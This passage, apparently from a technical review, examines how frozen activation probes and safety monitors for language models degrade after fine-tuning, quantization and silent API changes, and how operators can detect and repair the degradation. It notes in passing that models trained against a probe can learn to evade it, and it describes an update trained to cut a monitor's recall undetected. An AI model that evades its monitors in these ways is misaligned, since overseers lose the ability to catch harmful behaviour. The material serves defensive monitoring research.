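Big drops occurred in 16 of the 840 quantization cells (1.9%) and 752 of the 1,680 fine-tuning cells (45%). The contrast holds for any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07, with big drops in fewer than 7% of quantization cells and more than 35% of the cells in each fine-tuning family.

There is less independent evidence than the cell counts suggest. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight adapters, four for each model, and the merged and unmerged versions of each adapter failed in nearly the same cells. Duan's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the cells as independent. When Duan retrained the safety adapter with three random seeds, the median AUROC loss varied by at most 0.024, so one unlucky training run does not explain the loss. The table also can't show that a 4-bit base makes LoRA more harmful, because the QLoRA adapter was trained only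 on safety data, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data.

### Why some monitors lost more than others

Under the same updates, the privacy monitor had big drops seven times as often as the refusal monitor.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | 57.1% | 82–86% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 35.9% | 50–54% |
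| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 28–31% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 7.9% | 8–12% |

The last column is calculated from Duan's counts. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 big drops, so nearly all of each monitor's big drops must have come from fine-tuning. The privacy monitor usually had a big drop after fine-tuning.

Part of the spread in AUROC changes comes from the probes' different starting AUROCs. Under the normal model used earlier for rotated activations, losing a fifth of the separation between its two classes takes a probe from 0.848 to 0.794, but takes one that starts at 0.993 only to 0.975. By this measure, the median AUROC changes amount to a loss of about 31% of the separation for privacy, 12% for both harmfulness and high stakes, and 8% for refusal-compliance. The privacy monitor is still the most fragile, but its loss is only about four times that of the refusal-compliance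 monitor.

Duan offers two reasons for that fragility. Fine-tuning may easily shift the directions that encode details such as a phone number, and one of the three LoRA adapters directly retrained how the model handles personal data.

These results are discouraging for reliability probes for two reasons. First, probes for wrong answers usually start with an AUROC nearer to the privacy monitor's 0.85 than to the refusal monitor's 0.99 (Obeso and colleagues' probe for invented names and citations had an AUROC of 0.87). Second, many of them read the answer as well as the prompt. In a check on 12 cells, Duan found a loss of 0.082 for probes that read the response and 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. That check is small, but most of the benchmark tests only probes that read the prompt.

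The monitors ranked differently when compared by recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The high-stakes monitor lost the most recall, a median of 12 percentage points, although its median AUROC loss was only 0.014. These figures are noisy because each test set had at most about 150 negative prompts, so a 1% rate depends on no more than one or two of them.

### False alarms at an old threshold

Shire and Kim froze both the probe and its threshold. Their probes detect harmful prompts from one layer's activations, averaged over the prompt, and they chose the layer using only the old model. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts, this threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual prompts can move it. To reduce this effect, they split the harmless prompts between threshold-setting and testing in 1,000 ways and averaged the results.

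The first phase of tests covered seven model updates. Six went from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, and one went from the Llama 3 base model to the Llama 3.1 base model. Repeating two of these on a second dataset brought the total to nine tests. The second phase covered nine more updates, eight of which started from a model that already had some post-training. Some were new releases and others were single training steps such as DPO. Shire and Kim wrote down the rule for selecting these nine updates before they had any test scores for them.

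In the paper, a monitor "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less. The table shows six of the 18 tests.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 0.40 → 0.79 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 0.41 → 0.68 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
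| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 0.71 → 0.90 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 1.05 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.74 → 0.37 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The first ratio is an average over the 1,000 divisions, which is why it exceeds the 15-fold rise between the average rates.)

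Eight of the nine monitors in the first phase failed closed. In the second phase, two failed closed, one failed open and six stayed within the limits. Whenever a monitor failed closed, it also caught more harmful prompts, so the drawback was extra work for reviewers, which can be substantial. On a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, the monitor at the middle layer of Mistral-7B flagged 5% before the base-to-instruct update and 48% after it.

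The worrying case is the update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from v0.1 to v0.2. The monitor caught half as many harmful prompts as before, but its false alarms almost disappeared, so a team could easily mistake the failure for an improvement.

Eleven of the 18 monitors failed with thresholds set for 1% false positives, but only six failed with thresholds set for 5%. The five that failed only at 1% had ratios between 2.1 and 3.2 at that threshold and between 1.6 and 1.8 at 5%. This fits the theoretical prediction that strict thresholds fail worst. The failures are not specific to linear probes, since a small neural network used in place of the linear probe failed in seven of the nine first-phase tests.

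### What separates harmful updates from harmless ones

The first phase may have gone so much worse than the second because turning a base model into an assistant changes its activations more than later training does. The input format could also explain the gap, since Shire and Kim gave the models plain text in the first phase and mostly used each model's chat format in the second. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations. The reading position matters as well. In a variant that read only the last token of the formatted prompt, the upgrade from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from failing closed to failing open, though the variant also chose its layers again.

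Two concurrent studies that they cite support the first explanation. In one, with thresholds frozen across the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, updates to an already post-trained model changed the false-positive rate less than updates to a base model did. In the other, most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared at the supervised fine-tuning stage. The pharmacists' team fine-tunes a finished assistant, so its updates may affect a frozen probe less than updates to a base model would.

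In a controlled experiment, the fine-tuning data strongly affected how far a frozen probe's false-positive rate moved from its target. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for the base version of Mistral-7B on general instructions (Alpaca) or safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF) for 25, 100 or 400 steps. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times its target with the safety data. At every length of training, the average gap across layers between the actual and target rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, was five to six times as large with the safety data as with the general data. A second safety corpus gave similar results, but its conversations contained some of the test prompts.

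For all three corpora, the deviations were largest after 25 steps, the shortest training length, although Shire and Kim had predicted that longer training would do more damage. An operator therefore can't assume that a brief fine-tune is safe. Each corpus had only one training run per length, so the ordering of the three lengths could partly be chance.

### The registered predictions

Shire and Kim logged their predictions with dates in their own repository and reported all 137 entries. Of the 107 entries that contain a prediction, 69 held, 24 failed, five were unsupported, three were refuted and six had no verdict. They judged that in at least 16 of the 24 failures, the predicted effect was larger than the data showed.

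Shire and Kim did not predict how many monitors would fail open or closed. They chose the doubling and halving limits after seeing the first scores from phase one, so the counts are descriptive.

As described earlier, they explain the change in the false-positive rate by a shift and a rescaling of the harmless prompts' scores. They predicted that this explanation would hold to within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of the second-phase cells, and it held in 57 of 63. This was their main registered success, but the rate had hardly changed in most of those cells, which makes them easy to account for. Among the 22 cells where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the explanation worked in 17, and a constant shift alone worked in nine.

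### Would an AUROC check have caught these failures?

Duan's criteria would have caught almost none of the changes in false-positive rate. None of the 18 AUROCs changed by more than 0.006, and all 18 monitors still counted as sound under the criteria. Shire and Kim also applied the criteria to every layer they had tested in the first phase, a total of 156 cells. The false-positive rate had doubled or halved in about 103 cells, but the criteria flagged only two.

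Lowering the cut-off from 0.05 wouldn't fix the method. Across the 156 cells, the rank correlation between the AUROC loss and the change in the false-positive rate was 0.37 (interval −0.17 to 0.67). The OLMo-2 monitor's AUROC rose slightly while its false-positive rate increased almost sixfold. Rescoring the stored harmless prompts with the new model and counting how many were flagged would have exposed most of the failures.

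In Duan's benchmark, the probes in the 45% of fine-tuning cells with big drops rank prompts less accurately, which no new threshold can fix. The thresholds in the remaining 55% may still be unusable. The good result for quantization also concerns ranking, and neither study counted how many prompts the old threshold flagged after a move to 8 or 4 bits. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study of compressed models in which pruning, the removal of some weights, lowered a frozen probe's flag rate, so compression can change how often a fixed threshold flags prompts. Duan could probably check this for quantization by using the existing scores to count how many negative test prompts exceed the old model's threshold.

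### What a refitted probe recovers

Duan retrained probes on the new activations in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information had survived the updates. For example, if a frozen probe's AUROC had dropped from 0.95 to 0.85, retraining would typically bring it back to about 0.948. A label-free correction of the activations worked almost as well.

In Shire and Kim's tests, refitting the probe changed AUROC by a median of 0.002 over 16 sweeps of the layers, and by 0.006 for the steps from base to instruct models. The old weights were nearly as good as new ones, and only the threshold was badly off. Someone who compared only the AUROCs of the old and refitted probes might wrongly conclude that the old monitor was fine, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

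Reinforcement learning gives a less comfortable example. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list that assigns a task to each of several names, then some distracting text, and then a question about one name. A probe had to read the assigned task from the activations. They followed it through the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with a reward for correct code:

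| | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.864 | 0.714 |
| Probe refitted at each checkpoint | 0.864 | 0.792 |

Refitting recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 that the frozen probe lost, or 52%, far below Duan's 98%. With ten names on the list, the model's own accuracy also fell from 59% to 51%. Some of the information may therefore have become weaker or harder to read with a linear probe, and new probe weights can't repair that. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the comparison does not separate a change of direction from a loss of information.

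The loss that remained after refitting is less certain than the gap between the frozen and refitted probes, because refitted probes showed no clear decline in another measurement on the same training run. The probes read facts from the prompt and did not judge whether the model's answers were right. Their scores are accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with AUROCs.

Post-training can also make a property easier for a probe to detect. On OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the same kind of probe from 0.787 to 0.953, while the model's failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 questions. After an update like that, a frozen probe could keep its old accuracy and still be much less accurate than one trained on the updated model.

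All of these updates had purposes other than lowering a probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when developers train a model to lower a frozen probe's score, the model can learn to evade that probe and keep the unwanted behaviour.

### Truthfulness directions that carry over

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a truth-related probe can survive an update. It uses short statements that are plainly true or false, such as claims about which country a city is in. Each prompt showed four labelled examples and then asked the model to label a new statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". The paper's truthfulness direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, taken at the prompt's last token.

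One study fitted directions on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and used them as probes on a supervised fine-tuned version and on the full Instruct model. In each test, the probe was trained on five sets of statements and tested on a sixth. On the Instruct model, the base model's probes averaged 93.2% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for the Instruct model's own probes. On individual sets, the gap ranged from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points. On the supervised fine-tuned model, the base model's probes averaged 91.3% and the model's own probes averaged 90.6%. Results for Mistral-7B were similar.

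The base model's direction also worked for steering. Adding it to a post-trained model's activations, or subtracting it, flipped the model's labels about as effectively as that model's own direction did.

This is encouraging, but it is compatible with the threshold failures. Du and colleagues measured accuracy on true and false statements together, and this accuracy changes little when scores shift. In the earlier example of two normal distributions, a cut-off halfway between them gives an accuracy of 84% when both classes are equally common. Adding half a standard deviation to every score lowers the accuracy only to 81%, but it more than triples the false-positive rate at a threshold set for 1%.

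The direction may partly encode the word that the model is about to write, as well as whether the statement is true. The activation comes from the last token before the model writes "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the models label most of these statements correctly, so the two usually match. A probe that relied on the upcoming word would repeat the model's errors instead of detecting them. Testing the probe on statements that the model labels incorrectly would show whether it tracks truth or the model's answer.

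### Conflicting results for refusal

Du and colleagues found the opposite pattern for refusals. When they added Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own refusal direction to its activations, the model refused every harmless request in the test, compared with 8% when they added the base model's direction. The two directions had a very low cosine similarity. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with, so it had little refusal behaviour from which to extract a direction.

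A direction that fails to control a model can still be useful for monitoring it. Tsatsos's frozen probes for harmful requests kept their ranking accuracy in further-trained models, and Duan's refusal-compliance monitor was the most stable of the four. But refusal probes do not always keep their ranking accuracy. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos trained standard probes on XSTest, the set of safe and unsafe prompts Duan used for this monitor, and then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table shows the change in AUROC, averaged over the same six layers as in Duan's benchmark.

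| Update | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | −0.023 | −0.003 |
| NF4 | −0.036 | −0.002 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | −0.097 | −0.081 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | −0.080 | −0.051 |
| QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.093 | −0.048 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.098 | −0.058 |

Duan's median loss for this monitor was 0.005. The smaller model can't explain the whole difference, because both studies include Qwen2.5-7B, and the monitor's loss on it here was 0.048 to 0.081.

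Duan's figure covers many updates unrelated to refusals, since only 180 of the 630 refusal-compliance cells involved training on safety data. But this doesn't fully explain the figure, because the monitor's median losses were still only 0.001 to 0.010 in Duan's smaller set of tests on three adapters, including safety-trained ones.

The choice of average probably matters more. Duan reports medians, while Bakker and Louizos report means. If five layers each lose 0.01 of AUROC and the sixth loses 0.28, the median loss is 0.01 and the mean is 0.055, which is close to several results for Qwen2.5-7B. Duan's data are consistent with such a pattern, since one in six of the refusal-compliance cells in the smaller set of tests was bad enough to need repair. Bakker and Louizos say that the quantization losses on the 3-billion-parameter model were concentrated in one layer.

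A few bad layers could hardly explain all of the 0.08 to 0.10 lost on Qwen2.5-3B unless they failed much more severely than any that Duan saw. The rest of the difference may come from the training examples, since the choice of corpus strongly affected Shire and Kim's false-positive rates. However, frozen probes lost a median of only 0.009 of AUROC on Shire and Kim's own adapters, and Shire and Kim say they can't explain why this is so much less than in the other two studies. Results for each layer of Qwen2.5-7B from both groups would help settle this. Until then, operators should still check refusal probes and avoid relying on a single layer that nobody has tested after an update.

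The quantization rows also contradict one of the predictions from shift theory, that 4-bit storage would lower a probe's AUROC by about 0.01 or less and that 8-bit storage would barely change it. The prediction held for the 7-billion-parameter model, but for the 3-billion-parameter model AUROC fell by 0.036 at 4-bit and 0.023 at 8-bit.

### Frozen probes for a model's own mistakes

Very few studies have trained a probe to predict a model's errors, updated the model and then tested the same probe on the new errors. Among these studies, only the vision-language study mentioned earlier did so directly, and the ranking survived further training. This agrees with Shire and Kim's results on safety probes, but one study of a model that also processes images is weak evidence for a rule about text assistants.

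For text models, the closest evidence comes from moving probes between separately trained models. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. They described each activation by its angles to a shared set of reference examples, so that a probe trained on one model could run on another. Within a group of four models, transferred probes reached an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.818 for probes tested on the model they were trained on. On GPT-OSS-20B, a model outside the group, transferred probes scored 0.524, barely above chance. Its activations did contain information about correctness, since a probe trained on them reached 0.787.

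Ordinary probes, which use the raw activations, did even worse. On trivia questions, probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same activation size. Frozen probes appear to depend on the old and new models having a shared ancestry. If the pharmacists' team replaced its assistant with a model from another developer, it would probably need a new probe.

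None of this shows what fine-tuning on hospital documents would do to an error probe. The probe's AUROC could fall because it works less well on the new activations, or because the remaining errors are harder to recognise. Hu and colleagues had graded answers from before and after fine-tuning, and had trained a probe on each version of the model. They could have separated the two causes by also running the original model's probe on the fine-tuned model's activations.

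## Evidence from deployed systems

The experiments on frozen probes used open models that the researchers ran and updated themselves. On a commercial service, users change what they send and providers change how they run the model, and the monitor's owner may not be told about either change.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind has published test results for probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The published figures come from prepared sets of prompts, not live traffic, and the tested probes detect misuse rather than wrong answers.

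The most useful result for other monitors concerns longer prompts, an ordinary change of input. The team trained most of its probes and set every threshold on short prompts. It then placed harmful requests before, inside or after large bodies of code. Harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
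|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (linear probe) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention probe) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average in training, highest token score in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, with long prompts in the training data | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

(Most of the percentages for long harmful prompts match counts out of 231, so 3.0% is probably seven misses.)

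Training on long prompts worked about as well as using the ten-token windows but cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out.

Averaging token scores can obscure a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a 200-token prompt but −0.9993 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the weights must still sum to one. If each harmful token has 400 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request gets 99.8% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 4.3% in the long one, and the long prompt scores −0.74. Scoring each prompt by its highest average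 over ten consecutive tokens gives 5 for both.

In this example, lowering the threshold for long prompts could not fix the linear probe, because the request raises its score by only 0.0007, and scores on harmless prompts surely vary by more than that. It might fix the attention probe, whose score rises by 0.26. The real attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts, so there may have been room to lower its threshold, but error rates at a single threshold aren't enough to tell.

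Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer prompt has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each ten-token window independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless 200-token prompt triggers the monitor 0.002% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt triggers it 8.6% of the time. This is probably why using the single highest token score flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

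Some reliability scores are averages too. Suppose an answer has ten doubtful tokens with an entropy of 1 nat each, and the rest have 0.05 nats each. The mean token entropy is 0.24 nats if the answer has 50 tokens and 0.06 if it has 1,000. If the pharmacists' team deleted the prompt line asking for shorter answers, the monitor could therefore start to miss an invented dose that it used to catch. This example is calculated, not measured, and a probe that scores every token separately, like Obeso and colleagues' probe, would avoid the problem.

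The Gemini study varies the input and the probe's design, but it does not test the same probe across Gemini releases.

### Changes under the same name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in its March 2023 version to 51% in its June version, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when prompted to. GPT-3.5 improved a great deal over the same period. A monitor that caught half of GPT-4's errors in both months would have missed 8 wrong answers per hundred responses in March and about 25 in June. But these were openly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, so an operator could have known about the switch.

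Anthropic's customers had no such warning in August 2025, when faults in the company's serving systems began to degrade Claude's answers. The incident-response company Rootly lists three faults from Anthropic's postmortem:

- The system sent some short requests to servers meant for long ones.
- A misconfiguration corrupted the choice of tokens on one type of chip.
- A compiler fault sometimes dropped the most probable token.

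According to a status notice quoted by Willison (2025), one problem affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems internally, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

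The effect on a monitor would depend on the fault. If a server drops the most probable token but still reports raw log-probabilities, the replacement token has a low log-probability, and the uncertainty score rises as it should. The corruption fault instead gave high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, according to Learn Anthropic's unofficial summary, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A monitor based on token probabilities could then have scored a wrong token as nearly certain.

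### How to test whether a served model has changed

A customer can't inspect the weights of a hosted model, but can send it the same prompt every day and compare the responses. The test that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues propose needs only one token of output:

1. Send the single letter "x" several times and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest first tokens. Do the same again later.
2. Average each token's log-probability within each period. Repeated requests are necessary because the values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, for instance with the other requests that the server is processing.
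3. Compute S, the mean absolute difference between the two periods' averages.
4. Pool all the responses, split them at random into two groups and recompute S. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose two tokens average −0.50 and −1.20 in spring and −0.62 and −1.02 in autumn. S, the mean absolute change, is (0.12 + 0.18)/2 = 0.15. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.15, the p-value is 0.003 and chance is an unlikely explanation. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly testing would cost 14 cents a year.

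Only 23% of the endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) that the team could reach through the OpenRouter gateway returned log-probabilities. Other tests use only the text. One, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token. If completions from the same period agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and completions from different periods agree at 9, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It would be about zero if nothing had changed. In simulations with about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical distortion, such as quantization or a watermark, about three times in four.

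In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) made text-only testing much cheaper by searching for prompts on which two candidates for the first output token are almost tied. At a temperature of 0.01, shifting the gap between two tied logits by 0.05 changes the tokens' probabilities from 50% each to 99.3% and 0.7%, whereas at temperature 1 it changes them only to 51% and 49%. A few samples at the lowest temperature can therefore expose a very small change in the model.

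### How often the tests find changes

In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They raised an alarm only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They counted 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred independently at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 35% chance of changing at least once in six months, roughly the pharmacists' gap between spring and autumn.

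The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate, the chance of seeing no changes in that time would be about 0.3%, so OpenAI's endpoints were probably more stable. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability.

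No company confirmed the suspected changes that the team asked about. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The near-tie test is better corroborated. It found lasting changes at 8 of 53 mostly cheap endpoints in 23 days. One of them matched a changelog entry from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model. A customer who missed that entry would have kept sending requests to the old name and applied a threshold set for the old model to the new model's answers.

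An endpoint can also differ from the published model from the start. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 endpoints for Llama models gave different output distributions from Meta's released weights. A monitor that a team fits to its own copy of a model may therefore be a poor fit for a provider's copy, even when first deployed.

### What a detected change means for a monitor

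A positive test shows that responses to the test prompts have shifted. The tester has no grades for the answers to "x" and never runs the monitor on them, so the test can't show how the monitor's false-positive rate or recall has changed.

The ease of detecting a change is also a poor guide to how much it harms a monitor. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared hourly "fingerprints", each built from 800 short responses to fixed prompts. Their system detected a move from 16-bit to 8-bit weights at the next fingerprint, yet 8-bit storage lowered the AUROC of Duan's frozen safety probes by a median of only 0.002. The system took 18 fingerprints to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, but that cut would lower the semantic entropy of the sotorasib question from 0.76 to 0.69 nats, below the threshold of 0.7 in the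 earlier example.

LoRA fine-tuning was the hardest change for the log-probability test to detect and among the most damaging to Duan's probes. The two results aren't quite comparable, because Chauvin and colleagues trained their adapters very lightly, on at most 512 examples and at a low learning rate. Some of those adapters may also have been too weak to disturb a monitor.

Other alarms have harmless causes. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Shire and Kim's safety probe had almost the same false-alarm rate on two types of processor, so a switch like this may leave a monitor unaffected. On one provider's copy of the model Kimi K2, nearly every new fingerprint triggered an alarm, so an operator who refitted a monitor after each alarm would have to keep refitting it.

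A negative test offers limited reassurance, especially when a fault affects only some requests. If 16% of the test requests hit a fault like Anthropic's, the average would show only 16% of any shift in their log-probabilities, so the affected responses would have to differ by more than 6 nats per token on average to push S above 1.0. Anthropic's misrouting was also "sticky", according to Learn Anthropic, so users sent to the wrong server tended to return to it. The test account might therefore never have encountered the fault, even if some pharmacists were encountering it all day. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses the case where a provider deliberately sends only some requests to a substitute model. Its test prompts resemble ordinary traffic so that the provider can't single them out, but the test needs a trusted copy of the original model for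 comparison.

### Version rules and refitting

An operator can avoid many unexpected model changes by requesting a fixed version. Anthropic treats every current model ID as a fixed snapshot, even when the name contains no date. Before the 4.6 generation, it also offered short aliases, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, that point to the newest dated snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol. Google Cloud has offered an alias that always points to the latest stable Gemini model. If an operator fits a monitor's threshold using such an alias, the threshold can go out of date without any change to the operator's code. Some names have had no fixed equivalent. In the forum thread *Feature Request*, for example, a user asked OpenAI for a dated snapshot of gpt-5-chat-latest.

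Customers can receive different outputs from a pinned model version if the system serving it changes. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that models with the same snapshot date "are identical across all platforms and do not change", but faults that August changed what customers received under unchanged model names. OpenAI made a broader promise in 2023 that, for pinned models, "we won't make changes that impact the outputs", as quoted by a user in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. The lack of detected changes at OpenAI's endpoints is consistent with that promise.

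Providers also retire fixed versions. OpenAI's policy in *Deprecations* is normally to give customers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, six months after the announcement. Requests for a retired Gemini version typically return an error, according to Google Cloud. An error is safer for a monitor than Together AI's redirect because it can't be mistaken for a model's answer.

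There is little public information on whether companies refit their monitors at each release. OpenAI's notice policy gives customers time to evaluate replacement models and "test application behavior", but does not mention monitors or thresholds. Kramár and colleagues do not describe what Google does with its probes when it releases a new Gemini model. Even so, both companies may well refit or recheck their own monitors routinely.

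### Traffic without graded answers

Operators of deployed monitors can count flags, but the count can stay the same while the monitor gets much worse. In the earlier autumn example, the pharmacists' monitor flagged 95 answers per thousand and missed 50 errors. If a silent change raised the share of wrong answers to 20% and cut recall to 27.5%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 5%, the monitor would still flag 95 answers per thousand but would miss 145 errors.

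Reviewing the flagged answers would not reveal those misses, and in this example it would even be reassuring, because the share of flags that are correct rises from 53% to 58%. User complaints are also a biased sample, because a pharmacist who believes a wrong answer won't report it. Estimating recall requires grading a random sample of the answers that the monitor let through. None of the studies of changing endpoints did this, so they show that served models change, but not how many monitors have failed as a result.

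## Experiments on detecting and repairing a stale monitor

A stale monitor doesn't always need retraining. The table lists four steps, in order of effort, for a probe whose operator can run the new model and read its activations.

| Step | What the operator needs | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Count flags at the old threshold | Stored examples that should not trigger a flag | Nothing, but it measures the false-positive rate |
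| Reset the threshold | The same examples | The false-positive rate |
| Realign the activations | The same texts, run through the old and new models | Ranking |
| Refit the probe | New labels | Ranking and, with a new threshold and probability mapping, the operating point and calibration |

Scores based on token probabilities or repeated samples have no weights to realign or refit. Operators can instead reset the threshold, or restore calibration by using graded answers to fit a new mapping from score to probability. If the score no longer ranks answers well, they need a different score.

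### Checking the false-positive rate

Shire and Kim designed a check that needs no new labels. It runs the harmless prompts that set the old threshold T through the new model, and compares the mean and standard deviation of their scores before (μ₀, σ₀) and after (μ₁, σ₁). Treating both sets of scores as normally distributed, it estimates the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

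The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and T is 2.33. If an update raises the mean to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the estimated false-positive rate rises from 1.0% to 3.3%, so the check raises an alarm.

They tested the check on the 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from their first phase. They used separate harmless prompts to measure whether the false-positive rate had really doubled or halved. It had in about 103 of the combinations.

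| Test | Real failures caught | False alarms among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count of flags | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| Criteria based on AUROC | 1.9% | 0% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises many false alarms because it responds to any difference between two distributions, including differences far from the threshold. Counting flags works about as well as the formula, so an operator can skip the normal approximation.

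Neither method is exact, partly because a 1% rate on 1,000 prompts is only ten flags. If the true rate doubles, the expected count is 20 with a standard deviation of about 4, so a count of 16 would not be unusual. The formula did worst where few layers had failed. It missed about two of the three failures when Qwen2.5-7B went from base to instruction-tuned.

Checks on harmless prompts also can't detect a loss of recall. Shire and Kim showed this with an attack that trained an update to lower the scores of one category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts cut recall by at least ten percentage points without triggering the false-positive check or the AUROC criteria. Testing on a reserve of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category detected all three, but Shire and Kim designed this safeguard after seeing the attack's results.

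A reliability monitor can lose recall even when no one is attacking it, for instance when fine-tuning mainly corrects the errors the monitor used to catch. The pharmacists' team would therefore need to check wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Predicting which probes will fail

An operator with many probes may want to know which to test first. Duan trained models to predict the change in a frozen probe's AUROC from information available before testing the update. The inputs included the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUROC and calibration, the size of its weights, and how far apart the two classes were in the old activations.

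The kind of update and monitor already predicts much of the change, so Duan compared the models with eight lookup tables. One table predicts the average loss previously seen for the same update and monitor. The results below are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes when Duan left one group out of the training data.

| Group left out | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
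|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One language model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

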